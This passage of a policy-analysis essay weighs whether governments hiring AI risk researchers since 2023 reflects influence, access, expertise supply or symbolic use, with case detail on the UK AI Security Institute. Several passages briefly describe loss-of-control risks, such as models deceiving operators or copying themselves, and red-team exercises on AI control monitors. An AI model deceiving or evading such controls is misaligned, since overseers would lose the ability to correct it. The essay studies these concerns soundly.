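# Government appointments of AI risk researchers: a sign of influence, access or demand for expertise?

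## Why would a government appointment be read as a sign of influence?

Since 2023, several governments have appointed people who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some have tested AI models for the British and American governments or advised ministers, and others have worked with the European Commission or written reports for international panels. Observers often cite these appointments as proof that concern about catastrophic AI risk has gained political influence. Whether the appointments prove this depends on what the appointees can do in their posts and why each government chose them.

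### The concern and its reputation

One version of the concern is that people will misuse a capable model, for instance to build a biological weapon. Another is that companies will build systems that pursue aims nobody intended, and that humans will lose the ability to correct or stop them. People who hold the concern think such outcomes could damage a whole society or end humanity. Critics reply that the evidence for the worst cases is thin, and that attention to them draws effort away from harms AI already causes. By 2023 the concern had spread well beyond a small group. That May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

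In public, though, the concern had become tied to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Donors in the movement paid for much of the early research on AI risk, and its career advisers steered graduates towards the field, so damage to the movement also raised doubts about the concern's political standing. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known donor, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff and investors revolted and the board took him back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted him out had links to effective altruism, and both lost their seats. The board had cited a lack of candour rather than safety, but much of the press presented the episode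 as a defeat for people who worried about AI risk.

Britain founded a state institute for AI safety fifteen days before Altman's dismissal, and the United States was setting up its own. Both later hired people from the circles that had supposedly lost their credibility. These appointments were the most visible evidence of whether those circles still had political influence.

### The bodies and what they may do

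The British body began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small unit that Rishi Sunak's government set up to study the most capable AI models. It became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) during the international summit at Bletchley Park; Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute* dates the founding to 2 November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked it to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation here means a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The department's early priorities for testing were capabilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, which covers a model's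 ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

According to the same policy paper, the institute is not a regulator and does not determine regulation. It takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and its tests do not certify any system as safe. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and tied it more closely to national security and crime, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the defence industry's trade body, ADS. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department on his first day in office and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute has large resources for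 a body of its kind, listing £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. None of this gives it the power to compel companies. In November 2026 Burnham gave it the further task of publishing details of new international standards, but only "for discussion", and he asked companies to cooperate without obliging them to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

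President Biden ordered the creation of the American institute (US AISI), which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the department considers burdensome. The statement directs its testing to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control, one of the four British headings of 2023, is not among them. The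 American list is open-ended, so CAISI could still study loss of control, but an evaluator who wanted to do so had a firmer mandate at the British institute.

By October 2026 CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording matches Trump's order that agencies drop the term "artificial intelligence", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Other parts of the government have held the power to keep a model off the market. The administration blocked two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the ban, according to NDTV's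 *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NDTV also noted that the White House left CAISI out of a new programme on AI and cybersecurity the following month.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the group. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many purposes) under the AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents from providers and evaluate their models. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Office cannot change the Act, which is up to the European Parliament and the member states, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

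International expert panels have the least formal power. At Bletchley the participating countries agreed on a report about the state of the science, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the group writing it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology specified that the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is also meant to assess evidence rather than prescribe policy. Panel members can shape what governments accept as known, but no government has to act on their findings.

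### Who counts as an AI risk researcher

Here, an AI risk researcher is someone who, before their appointment, publicly argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for a whole society or for humanity, or did research on that premise. This excludes officials who took up the subject after their appointment because their job required it.

Paul Christiano's appointment is a clear case. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, dated 16 April 2024, named him head of AI safety at US AISI. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, and had run a team on the same problem at OpenAI. According to the longer notice from the U.S. Department of Commerce, he would design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable of their time, and contribute guidance on reducing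 their risks.

Elizabeth Kelly, who directed that institute, was a lawyer who had worked on economic policy in the White House, where she helped prepare Biden's executive order on AI. She knew how to move a policy through government but had no earlier body of work on catastrophic risk.

Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, before serving as interim director of UK AISI from late 2025 to August 2026. His official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents and advice on defence policy. He had been in government since 2007, Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

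Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then UK AISI, is harder to classify. In April 2023, two months before the government named him, he published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" and warned that such a system could destroy humanity. Read literally, "publicly argued" would include him. This tally leaves him out because he was a technology investor and entrepreneur rather than a researcher, and his essay commented on other people's work. A broader definition of "researcher" would include him, and a tally this small can depend heavily on such choices.

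Apart from Hogarth, the people with a background in AI risk at both institutes mostly held technical posts below the director or chair. Christiano held one such post. In London, Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist and Jade Leung became chief technology officer, both after leading teams at AI companies.

### Appointments as an indicator

An indicator is something people can observe and take as evidence of something they cannot. Economists who distrust a country's official growth figures sometimes look at its electricity use, because factories and offices need power. This works as long as electricity use and output move together. If the country closes its steel mills and opens software firms, electricity use can fall while output rises.

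An appointment can be read as a sign of influence because it is easier to observe than influence itself. Establishing influence requires knowing what a government would have done without the adviser, and most advice leaves no public record. Governments announce appointments on a known date, with names that anyone can count, and sometimes disclose whom the adviser will report to. When Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would answer directly to the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, and to the science secretary. That reporting line is good evidence that she could get a hearing, but it does not show what the government decided differently because of her.

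A count of names also leaves out what happens after the announcement. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, to run CAISI, and he left within a week. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Such a count gives Burns the same weight as an official who stays for years. It also misses officials who stay on in smaller roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new advisory titles for Leung and explained further down that she was giving up both of her full-time roles for personal reasons.

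Appointments also differ in what they suggest about influence. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, took Beaumont's arrival as a sign that the institute was moving away from safety and towards security and defence. But thirteen months later, the British prime minister used a letter from the institute to warn about loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted the letter on 30 November 2026 when he told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them.

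Neither of the men who signed that letter came to government as an AI risk researcher. They are the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), writing in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes Henry de Zoete as a start-up founder and long-standing government adviser on technology. Nate Burnikell is a career civil servant whose earlier work included schemes for Ukrainian refugees and the response to COVID-19, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. A list of appointments is not enough to determine whether researchers on the staff supplied the analysis behind the letter or the directors reached their view from the companies' published results.

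So the same appointment is open to four readings, and it takes evidence beyond the appointment itself to choose between them:

- Influence: a decision, rule, budget or mandate differs from what it would have been without the appointee or the views the appointee brought.
- Access: decision-makers hear the appointee, whether or not any decision changes.
- Expertise supply: the state hires a scarce skill and uses it for aims it already had.
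- Symbolic use: the state appoints an expert mainly to make its policy look informed or responsible.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Britain founds UK AISI | Digital Policy Alert |
| 16 April 2024 | Paul Christiano becomes head of AI safety at US AISI | NIST |
| 14 February 2025 | UK AISI becomes the AI Security Institute | ADS |
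| 3 June 2025 | US AISI becomes CAISI | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| August 2025 | Jade Leung becomes the Prime Minister's AI adviser | Markson |
| October 2025 | UK AISI names Adam Beaumont interim director | Hersey |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves CAISI within a week; Chris Fall succeeds him | NDTV |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | Stanciuc |
| July 2026 | UK AISI moves to the Cabinet Office | Raconteur |
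| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models begin to apply in the EU | AI Act |
| August 2026 | Henry de Zoete becomes director of UK AISI | UKTN |
| End of September 2026 | Leung leaves her full-time posts for advisory ones | Cabinet Office |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham cites UK AISI's letter in Parliament | The Straits Times |

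## How can influence, access and expertise supply be told apart?

The four readings can be true at the same time or one after another. An adviser with influence almost always has access too. A government may hire a researcher to run tests, come to value her judgement, and only then change a decision because of it. An adviser who once changed decisions may keep the title long after ministers have stopped listening. The question is therefore which reading dominates in a given case and period. To keep the readings distinct, "access" from here on means access that did not change a decision.

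### What each reading predicts

If influence is the main explanation, the appointee should have moved at least one decision, even a small one, in the direction he or she favoured. An extra item in a testing programme counts if officials would have left it out without the appointee. If the government accepted advice only when it matched existing plans, that would count against influence. A later reversal is weaker evidence against it, since influence can be real but short-lived.

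If an appointment mainly provides access, the appointee attends meetings and gets papers to ministers, but the government makes the same decisions it would have made anyway. Access usually depends on one person's goodwill, so it should shrink when that person leaves. A decision that changed on the appointee's advice would count against this reading, as would evidence that ministers never consulted the appointee.

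Access to government does not always lead to influence. Advisers often stay silent to keep their access, and those who do so to protect their future influence may never use it. *Advice and Dissent* (2019), on American government advisers, describes how rarely they take a disagreement to the public. They fear losing their effectiveness inside the government and doubt that speaking out would achieve much. Many have also spent years climbing a hierarchy of advisory committees, and their standing among colleagues depends partly on their place in it.

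The sociologist Philip Selznick described a related process, which he called co-optation, in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency for regional development. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes his definition, in which an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, which an organisation uses when it needs to look legitimate or reach the public more easily, from informal co-optation, which it uses when it has to adjust to pressure from people who already hold power in the community. Newcomers should gain more from informal co-optation, because they can withhold something the organisation needs. Without votes or land, AI risk researchers get their leverage from scarce skill and from the embarrassment they could cause as critics, both of which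 vary a good deal between researchers.

Later research suggests that co-optation can shift control in either direction. Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, used case studies, an experiment and a national dataset to study villages in rural China. He argues that when the leaders of a village group joined local political bodies, the state gained control over the group rather than becoming more responsive to it, and could requisition land and enforce family planning with less risk of collective resistance. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, which used five years of performance data from 500 organisations, found that outside members of an organisation's network could instead bias its actions towards its more advantaged clients. Neither setting closely resembles an AI institute, and a researcher in London can resign and criticise the government in a way that a Chinese village leader cannot.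 Still, the two studies are a good reason not to infer who controls whom from an appointment alone.

If an appointment mainly supplies expertise, the government should be able to describe the job without mentioning the appointee's opinions. For example, it may need someone who can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and would hire an equally skilled sceptic of AI risk. The results would go to officials who had already asked for them. This reading is less likely if the mandate grows after the appointment to cover dangers the appointee had long warned about, or if the government passed over a more skilled candidate for one with well-known views.

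Symbolic use should produce plenty of publicity and little interest in the work itself. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven ways policymakers use research, and one of them, tactical use, closely matches this description. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, an agency may ally itself with well-known researchers to raise its prestige, point to research under way to deflect criticism, or fund so much research that grateful academics defend its budget.

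Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, made this kind of observation checkable by outsiders. She separated three uses of expert knowledge. Instrumental use improves what an organisation does. Legitimising use supports its claim to money or to a policy area by showing others that it consults experts. Substantiating use backs a position it already holds in a dispute. She expected instrumental use mainly where an organisation's standing depends on its results, and legitimising use where it depends on statements and decisions. She expected substantiating use in contested policy areas where opponents accept evidence as a way to settle disputes.

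Boswell's test case was the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research and data for policy. She interviewed nine officials, sat in on three meetings and collected ten questionnaires. Outside the small group that ran the network, few staff in the responsible directorate knew of its studies. A study on the reception of asylum seekers came out after the relevant directive was in force. Meanwhile, the Commission paid for glossy brochures and sent them to members of the European Parliament. The network's function changed from about 2004, as the Commission began to choose topics closer to its own proposals. Its function also differed by rank. Senior managers liked studies that could support the Commission's positions, while the staff who ran the network insisted that it informed policy.

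Boswell chose a directorate that she thought especially likely to use knowledge for show, so her case is not evidence of how common the practice is. *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2009) goes further and argues that policymakers are just as likely to value expertise for the authority it gives them as for its help in improving policy. If that is even roughly right, symbolic use is worth considering seriously for every appointment, even when the appointee does excellent work.

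### Six tests

Because the readings predict different things, six tests can help to separate them.

| Test | Influence | Access | Expertise supply | Symbolic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Budget, staff and freedom to publish | A line to a senior figure and little else | Staff and equipment for a set task | A title and few staff |
| Origin of the appointment | Officials wanted the appointee's view of the danger | A patron wanted a trusted voice | A department lacked a skill | Officials wanted to answer criticism |
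| Costly advice | The government sometimes follows it | Ministers listen, then decline | It rarely comes up | Officials avoid asking for it |
| Trace | Leads to a changed decision | Ends at a meeting | Leads to a task already planned | Ends at a press release |
| Survival | Post and mandate outlast the patron | Both fade with the patron | The post lasts while the need lasts | The post lasts while it brings good publicity |
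| Successor | Shares the concern or acts on it | Is the new patron's choice | Has the skill, whatever their views | Has a well-known name |

Each test gets one of four marks: met, partly met, not met, or no evidence. "Met" means the result is what one would expect if there were influence. "No evidence" is kept separate from "not met" because a gap in the public record is only weak evidence that a test was not met. Adding up the marks would be a mistake because costly advice and a trace are much stronger evidence of influence than formal powers are. A case that meets only the four weaker tests is still weak evidence of influence.

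Formal powers are the easiest to check. The four that matter here are a budget, staff, a reporting line to a senior decision-maker, and the right to publish without permission. A post with three or four of them meets the test, and one with one or two partly meets it. The result indicates roughly the most an appointee could do through the post. The British institute's larger budget, for instance, means it could do more than its American counterpart, but does not show that any minister decided differently. Freedom to publish is especially important because people often have to stay silent in return for access. A report that embarrassed the government is better evidence of that freedom than a clause in a founding document.

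The best evidence of why officials made an appointment comes from before the announcement: a vacancy notice, a minister's earlier speech, or an account by whoever made the choice. The test is met if officials wanted the appointee's view of the danger, partly met if they wanted both the view and the skill, and not met if they wanted only the skill or only a name. Official labels can mislead. *Fairly Balanced*, Brown's study of the American law that requires balance on federal advisory committees, found that officials judge members classified as experts by professional competence, but members classified as representatives by political interests. Brown argues that this double standard promotes the politicised advice it should prevent. Under that standard, if a minister chooses an AI researcher for her opinions but announces her as a technical expert, nobody in government needs to examine those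 opinions.

One test of an appointee's influence is whether the government follows advice that has a downside for it. Applying the test requires knowing what the appointee recommended, what the government's position was beforehand, and what it stood to lose by agreeing. It might lose money, quarrel with a company or an ally, or have to admit that an earlier policy was wrong. The test is met if the government changed its position and accepted the downside, and partly met if it adopted a diluted version of the advice. Following advice that has no downside is almost no evidence of influence, because a government will often do so whoever recommends it.

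Some cases are hard to classify even when all three facts are known. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019), Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy had a science committee that shared their interest in a nuclear test-ban treaty and helped them stand up to opponents. A president who wants a policy but lacks the technical arguments for it may give way, so the committee influenced the outcome if its support kept either president from doing so. But it did not persuade them to want a treaty, so "partly met" seems the fair mark.

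Many advisers never recommend a policy. In 2007 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in policy, which the blog Pannell Discussions summarises. A pure scientist makes results available and does not mind whether anyone uses them. A science arbiter answers policymakers' factual questions without recommending anything, while an issue advocate argues for one option over another. An honest broker tries to widen the range of options, and 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* adds that brokers are more often organisations than people. Only the issue advocate reliably gives advice that a government can visibly follow or refuse. Everyone else should usually get "no evidence" on this test, including the international panels that may not recommend policy.

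An arbiter can still shape policy by choosing the questions. An institute that tests models for loss of control draws ministers' attention to that danger without advising them to act on it. This is acceptable if the institute explains its choice. But when an expert hides a policy preference behind seemingly neutral science, it becomes what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*.

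A trace is a documented chain from the appointee's advice or work to a particular decision. A full chain has four links: the advice came before the decision, the decision-maker received it, the decision contains something specific to it, and nobody else was offering the same thing. A case with all four links meets the test, and a case with the first two and some sign of the third partly meets it. The fourth link is the hardest to establish, and enthusiasts tend to skip it. If three companies, an allied government and the appointee all proposed the same reporting rule, its adoption is weak evidence of the appointee's influence.

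The absence of any trace of influence should only slightly lower the probability that it occurred. *Carrie Conaway recommends research for policy's sake* discusses a 1977 article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". Conaway thinks this use is probably far more common than direct use. A minister who has absorbed a researcher's view of the danger may act on it two years later without remembering where it came from. It is also a mistake to accept a body's own account of its success. In Boswell's case, the officials who ran the migration network said that it fed into policy, but the colleagues who drafted policy had barely heard of it. A claim of influence needs support from the person who made the decision or from the text of the decision.

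The survival test concerns the post and its mandate rather than the person. According to *Scientists as Policy Advisers*, which draws on a 1971 dissertation, scientists do not ordinarily make a career of advisory boards and rarely serve continuously for long, so a researcher who returns to a university after two years is following the usual pattern. The test is met when the post, its resources and its tasks all outlast a change of government or the departure of a patron. It is partly met when the body continues with different tasks, as the American institute did in 2025. Until the government changes or the patron leaves, there is no evidence. A body may also survive because governments often find it easier to rename a body than to close it, or it may serve a new purpose under its old name, as Boswell's network did.

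The last test is whether the successor held the concern before the appointment and whether they act on it in the post. A successor who does both meets the test. So does one who arrives without the concern and later acts on it, provided the institution's work changed their mind. That would arguably be stronger evidence of influence than another like-minded hire, because the concern would no longer depend on who holds the job. The directors who signed the British institute's letter of November 2026 might be such a case, but only if its staff, rather than the news, persuaded them. A government can also hire a like-minded successor without seeking one. Few people know how to test frontier models, and a good share of them learned the work because AI risk worried them, so a government that recruits purely for skill will keep hiring people who share the concern.

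### A worked example

An appointment alone does little to distinguish influence, access and supply, because governments make such appointments for all three reasons. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an observer initially gives each reading a probability of one third, then estimates that the probability of the appointment would be 0.8 under influence, 0.7 under access and 0.7 under supply. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the appointment under that reading, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability of influence rises from 0.33 to 0.36, and the other two fall to 0.32.

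Now suppose the government changes and the post survives with its mandate intact. The observer gives this a probability of 0.6 under influence, 0.15 under access and 0.4 under supply. The figure for access is lowest because access depends most on the patron. Multiplying again gives 0.48, 0.105 and 0.28, which rescale to about 0.55, 0.12 and 0.32. This later evidence changes the probabilities far more than the announcement did, mostly by making access unlikely.

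The result depends heavily on the inputs, as a few changes show.

| Assumption | Influence | Access | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment only | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Post survives with its mandate | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Post survives, with survival at 0.7 under supply | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Post survives, from starting odds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Post or mandate does not survive | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

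The most debatable figure is the 0.4 chance of survival under supply. It is too low if a new government needs model testing just as much as the old one did, which may be the case. At about 0.69, supply and influence come out level. Anyone confident that survival proves influence is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that governments readily close technical units they still need. Under almost any plausible numbers, survival is good evidence against mere access, but it only modestly helps to distinguish influence from supply. Stronger evidence would be that the government followed advice that went against its interests, or that the advice left a trace in its decisions.

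Adding symbolic use to the calculation makes the bare appointment weaker evidence. A government that wants to appear responsible has good reason to announce an expert, so the appointment might have a probability of 0.9 under that reading. If all four readings start at 0.25, then after the announcement symbolic use rises to 0.29 and influence only to 0.26, while access and supply fall to 0.23 each.

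Multiplying also assumes that, under any given reading, the pieces of evidence are independent of each other. The tests often violate this assumption. If a minister makes a single decision to keep a post and fill it with a like-minded successor, the post's survival and the choice of successor are nearly the same piece of evidence. Counting both in full would make the case for influence look much stronger than it is.

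### Errors in counting and causation

Listing the famous appointments is the simplest way to study them, but it biases the result. Famous people attract coverage when they arrive and when they leave, so the list exaggerates both successes and failures. Fame also makes an expert useful for symbolic purposes, so the list probably contains more symbolic appointments than a random sample would. Well-known individuals may also matter less than they once did. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, grants that a small group of past advisers had influence, but argues that governments now have larger and more capable technical staffs and that a single scientist's voice gets lost among many. In that environment, thirty unknown evaluators could affect policy more than one famous chief scientist.

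A list of names also doesn't show what share of all government science appointments went to AI risk researchers. The National Academies' *Science and Technology Appointments to Federal Advisory Committees* reports that the United States had more than 1,000 federal advisory committees in 2008, and that half of them had a major scientific or technical component. The figures are old, but they give a sense of scale. Governments appoint scientists all the time, and most of those appointments are not evidence of a movement's political strength. Ten AI risk researchers in federal posts would look like a trend in a newspaper, but they would be a tiny share of federal advisers.

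It is more useful to compare the people the government hired with those it could have hired. Suppose 30 of an institute's 100 technical staff had worked on catastrophic risk before they joined. If 30% of everyone qualified for the work had the same background, the institute's hiring would show no preference for researchers worried about catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have measured the percentage among qualified people, and without it the institute's own percentage is hard to interpret. Judging advisers' influence similarly requires knowing how many recommendations they made, because five accepted out of six would suggest far more influence than five out of sixty, but advisers seldom publish the recommendations that ministers refused.

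Reverse causation is a harder problem. A government that already worries about AI can hire researchers who share that worry and then carry out the policy it had already planned, so the policy can match their views perfectly even if they didn't influence it. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* says that officials tend to choose scientists whose political views resemble their own, because they often rely on an adviser's political and scientific judgement together, and that American presidents routinely picked science advisers this way. Britain's institute may also be a case of reverse causation, because Sunak's government had set up the taskforce before the researchers it hired could advise from inside.

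Those researchers, or people who thought like them, may still have influenced the founding. Their public arguments may have persuaded ministers earlier, when none of them held a post. The appointments would then be a result of influence rather than its cause. An observer can partly check this by comparing the government's stated aims in the months before an appointment with those in the year after. If the aims were already in place, the appointment did not create them, though the researchers' earlier arguments may have contributed to them.

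Events can also change policy, whoever is advising the government. A serious cyberattack using an AI model, for example, might lead a government to tighten its rules. The best check is to compare that government with another that faced the same event without such an adviser. If both tightened their rules in similar ways, the event probably explains most of the change. If only the government with the adviser acted, or if it adopted a specific plan that the adviser had written months earlier, the adviser deserves part of the credit. Comparisons can also keep researchers from being blamed unfairly. The British and American institutes both turned towards security in 2025, under governments of opposite political leanings, so a cause common to both countries is at least as plausible as a failure by the researchers in either one.

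## What did AI risk researchers in the British government change?

Britain is a good place to look for the influence of AI risk researchers because they have worked in its government since 2023, under three prime ministers, and helped to build a well-funded institute. They probably helped to keep loss of control on the state's research agenda, and the institute's test results have reached ministers several times. But no public document shows that they brought about a law or other binding rule for AI companies.

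### Recruitment, 2023 to 2024

The government's interest in frontier AI began before it hired any AI risk researchers. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce with £100 million, mainly to help Britain build and adopt general-purpose models. The next month Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. In June he chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, and its work turned towards safety. Going by this sequence, company leaders did at least as much as researchers to interest Sunak in the subject.

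By September 2023 Hogarth had an advisory board that included two AI risk researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, alongside the director of GCHQ, other national security officials and a senior doctor. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who worked on alignment, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor known for work on estimating the uncertainty of models' predictions, became research director. Jade Leung joined that autumn from OpenAI, where she had led the governance team. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a research director in April 2024. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at DeepMind, took a similar post.

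Krueger, Leung and Irving clearly count as AI risk researchers. Gal and Summerfield are less clear cases because both had made their names in other fields. This mix is some evidence that the taskforce wanted strong scientists in general and found some of them among people who worried about catastrophe.

Their posts let them decide what to study, within the AI Security Institute's mandate, but ministers decided what to do about the findings. The researchers had resources that few academic groups could match. Besides its budget and technical staff, the institute lists priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

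The choice of research questions is therefore the first place to look for an effect. In *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 essay on his time at the institute, Irving describes setting up a team to work on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The institute also began research on AI control, methods that keep a system safe even if it works against its operators. In these experiments, one team simulated a company's defences, because according to Irving no developer had any in place, and another team attacked them. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, but does not claim that the institute's work was the reason.

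A department interested only in cyberattacks would have had little reason to fund this research. But loss of control was already one of the institute's testing priorities when it was founded, months before Irving started. Krueger, Gal and Leung had joined by then and may have helped make it a priority, as may Hogarth or officials who had listened to the companies. The surviving public record does not show who did.

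### What the renaming removed

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. This change mainly hurt people who worried about discrimination by AI systems, rather than those who worried about catastrophe.

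In a letter that he promised to place in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In June 2026 the institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. It had even kept some of its work on society, including research on how AI systems could influence people's views and how critical sectors could withstand rapid adoption. This is conjecture, but the new name may have protected some of this research, because a government intent on growth finds security easier to defend than safety.

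The research on control also reached Parliament before the incidents of summer 2026. In January 2026, ten months before Andy Burnham's warning, a speaker in a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI cited the institute's work on capabilities that would test the limits of human control, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

### The move to the centre of government

Leung became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025, a role the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had held before her. The government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), described a job focused largely on AI's opportunities. She was to help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects, in support of the government's plan for growth, and to split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

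When Leung gave up both full-time roles in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her in the Cabinet Office announcement with building the institute, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up the construction of data centres. Apart from the institute, these achievements served aims the government already had, and none of them constrained an AI company. Tributes are selective, though, and a minister is unlikely to mention an argument that his adviser won against him.

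Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, was also promoted, though he was a civil servant rather than an AI risk researcher. In 2025 he became interim director general for AI in the science department, as Transformer reported, and Adam Beaumont replaced him at the institute. In August 2026 he was appointed to run the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He had worked with the researchers for about two years and could plausibly have passed their views to more senior people in government, but he has not publicly confirmed this.

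Burnham created this taskforce in July 2026, the same week he dissolved the science department. Despite the similar name, it has a different purpose from Hogarth's 2023 taskforce. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) described its aims as better public services, growth and wider adoption of AI. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it, and it reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) said the taskforce would put AI at the very centre of government for the first time.

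UK AISI moved into the same central office. Verdict reported that critics feared the reorganisation would weaken the government's focus on AI safety. The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, but also placed it alongside a unit whose main job is to increase the use of AI.

The following month Henry de Zoete became the institute's director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had no research record on AI risk, but UKTN reported that he had played a key role in setting up the institute.

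| Post | Holders in order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director of UK AISI | Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont (interim), Henry de Zoete | De Zoete |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Successor unclear |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Successor unclear |
| Prime Minister's AI adviser | Matt Clifford, Jade Leung | Successor unclear |

Irving ends his essay by inviting experienced research directors to apply for his job, and he planned to keep advising the institute after leaving for family reasons. Leung is now vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Vallance's taskforce. The Cabinet Office said in September that a new adviser to the Prime Minister would follow "in due course". The two AI risk researchers who had held the most senior full-time posts both moved to advisory roles in the same year. Whether researchers with similar views will replace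 them is one of the larger unknowns.

### From technical work to decisions

Irving says he saw many examples of technical research informing important policy choices, and he describes two that outsiders can partly check. In his first days at the institute, officials asked him to comment on whether the wording of the Seoul commitments was technically correct. Sixteen AI companies made these commitments at an international summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish how it would measure severe risks, to set thresholds for them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

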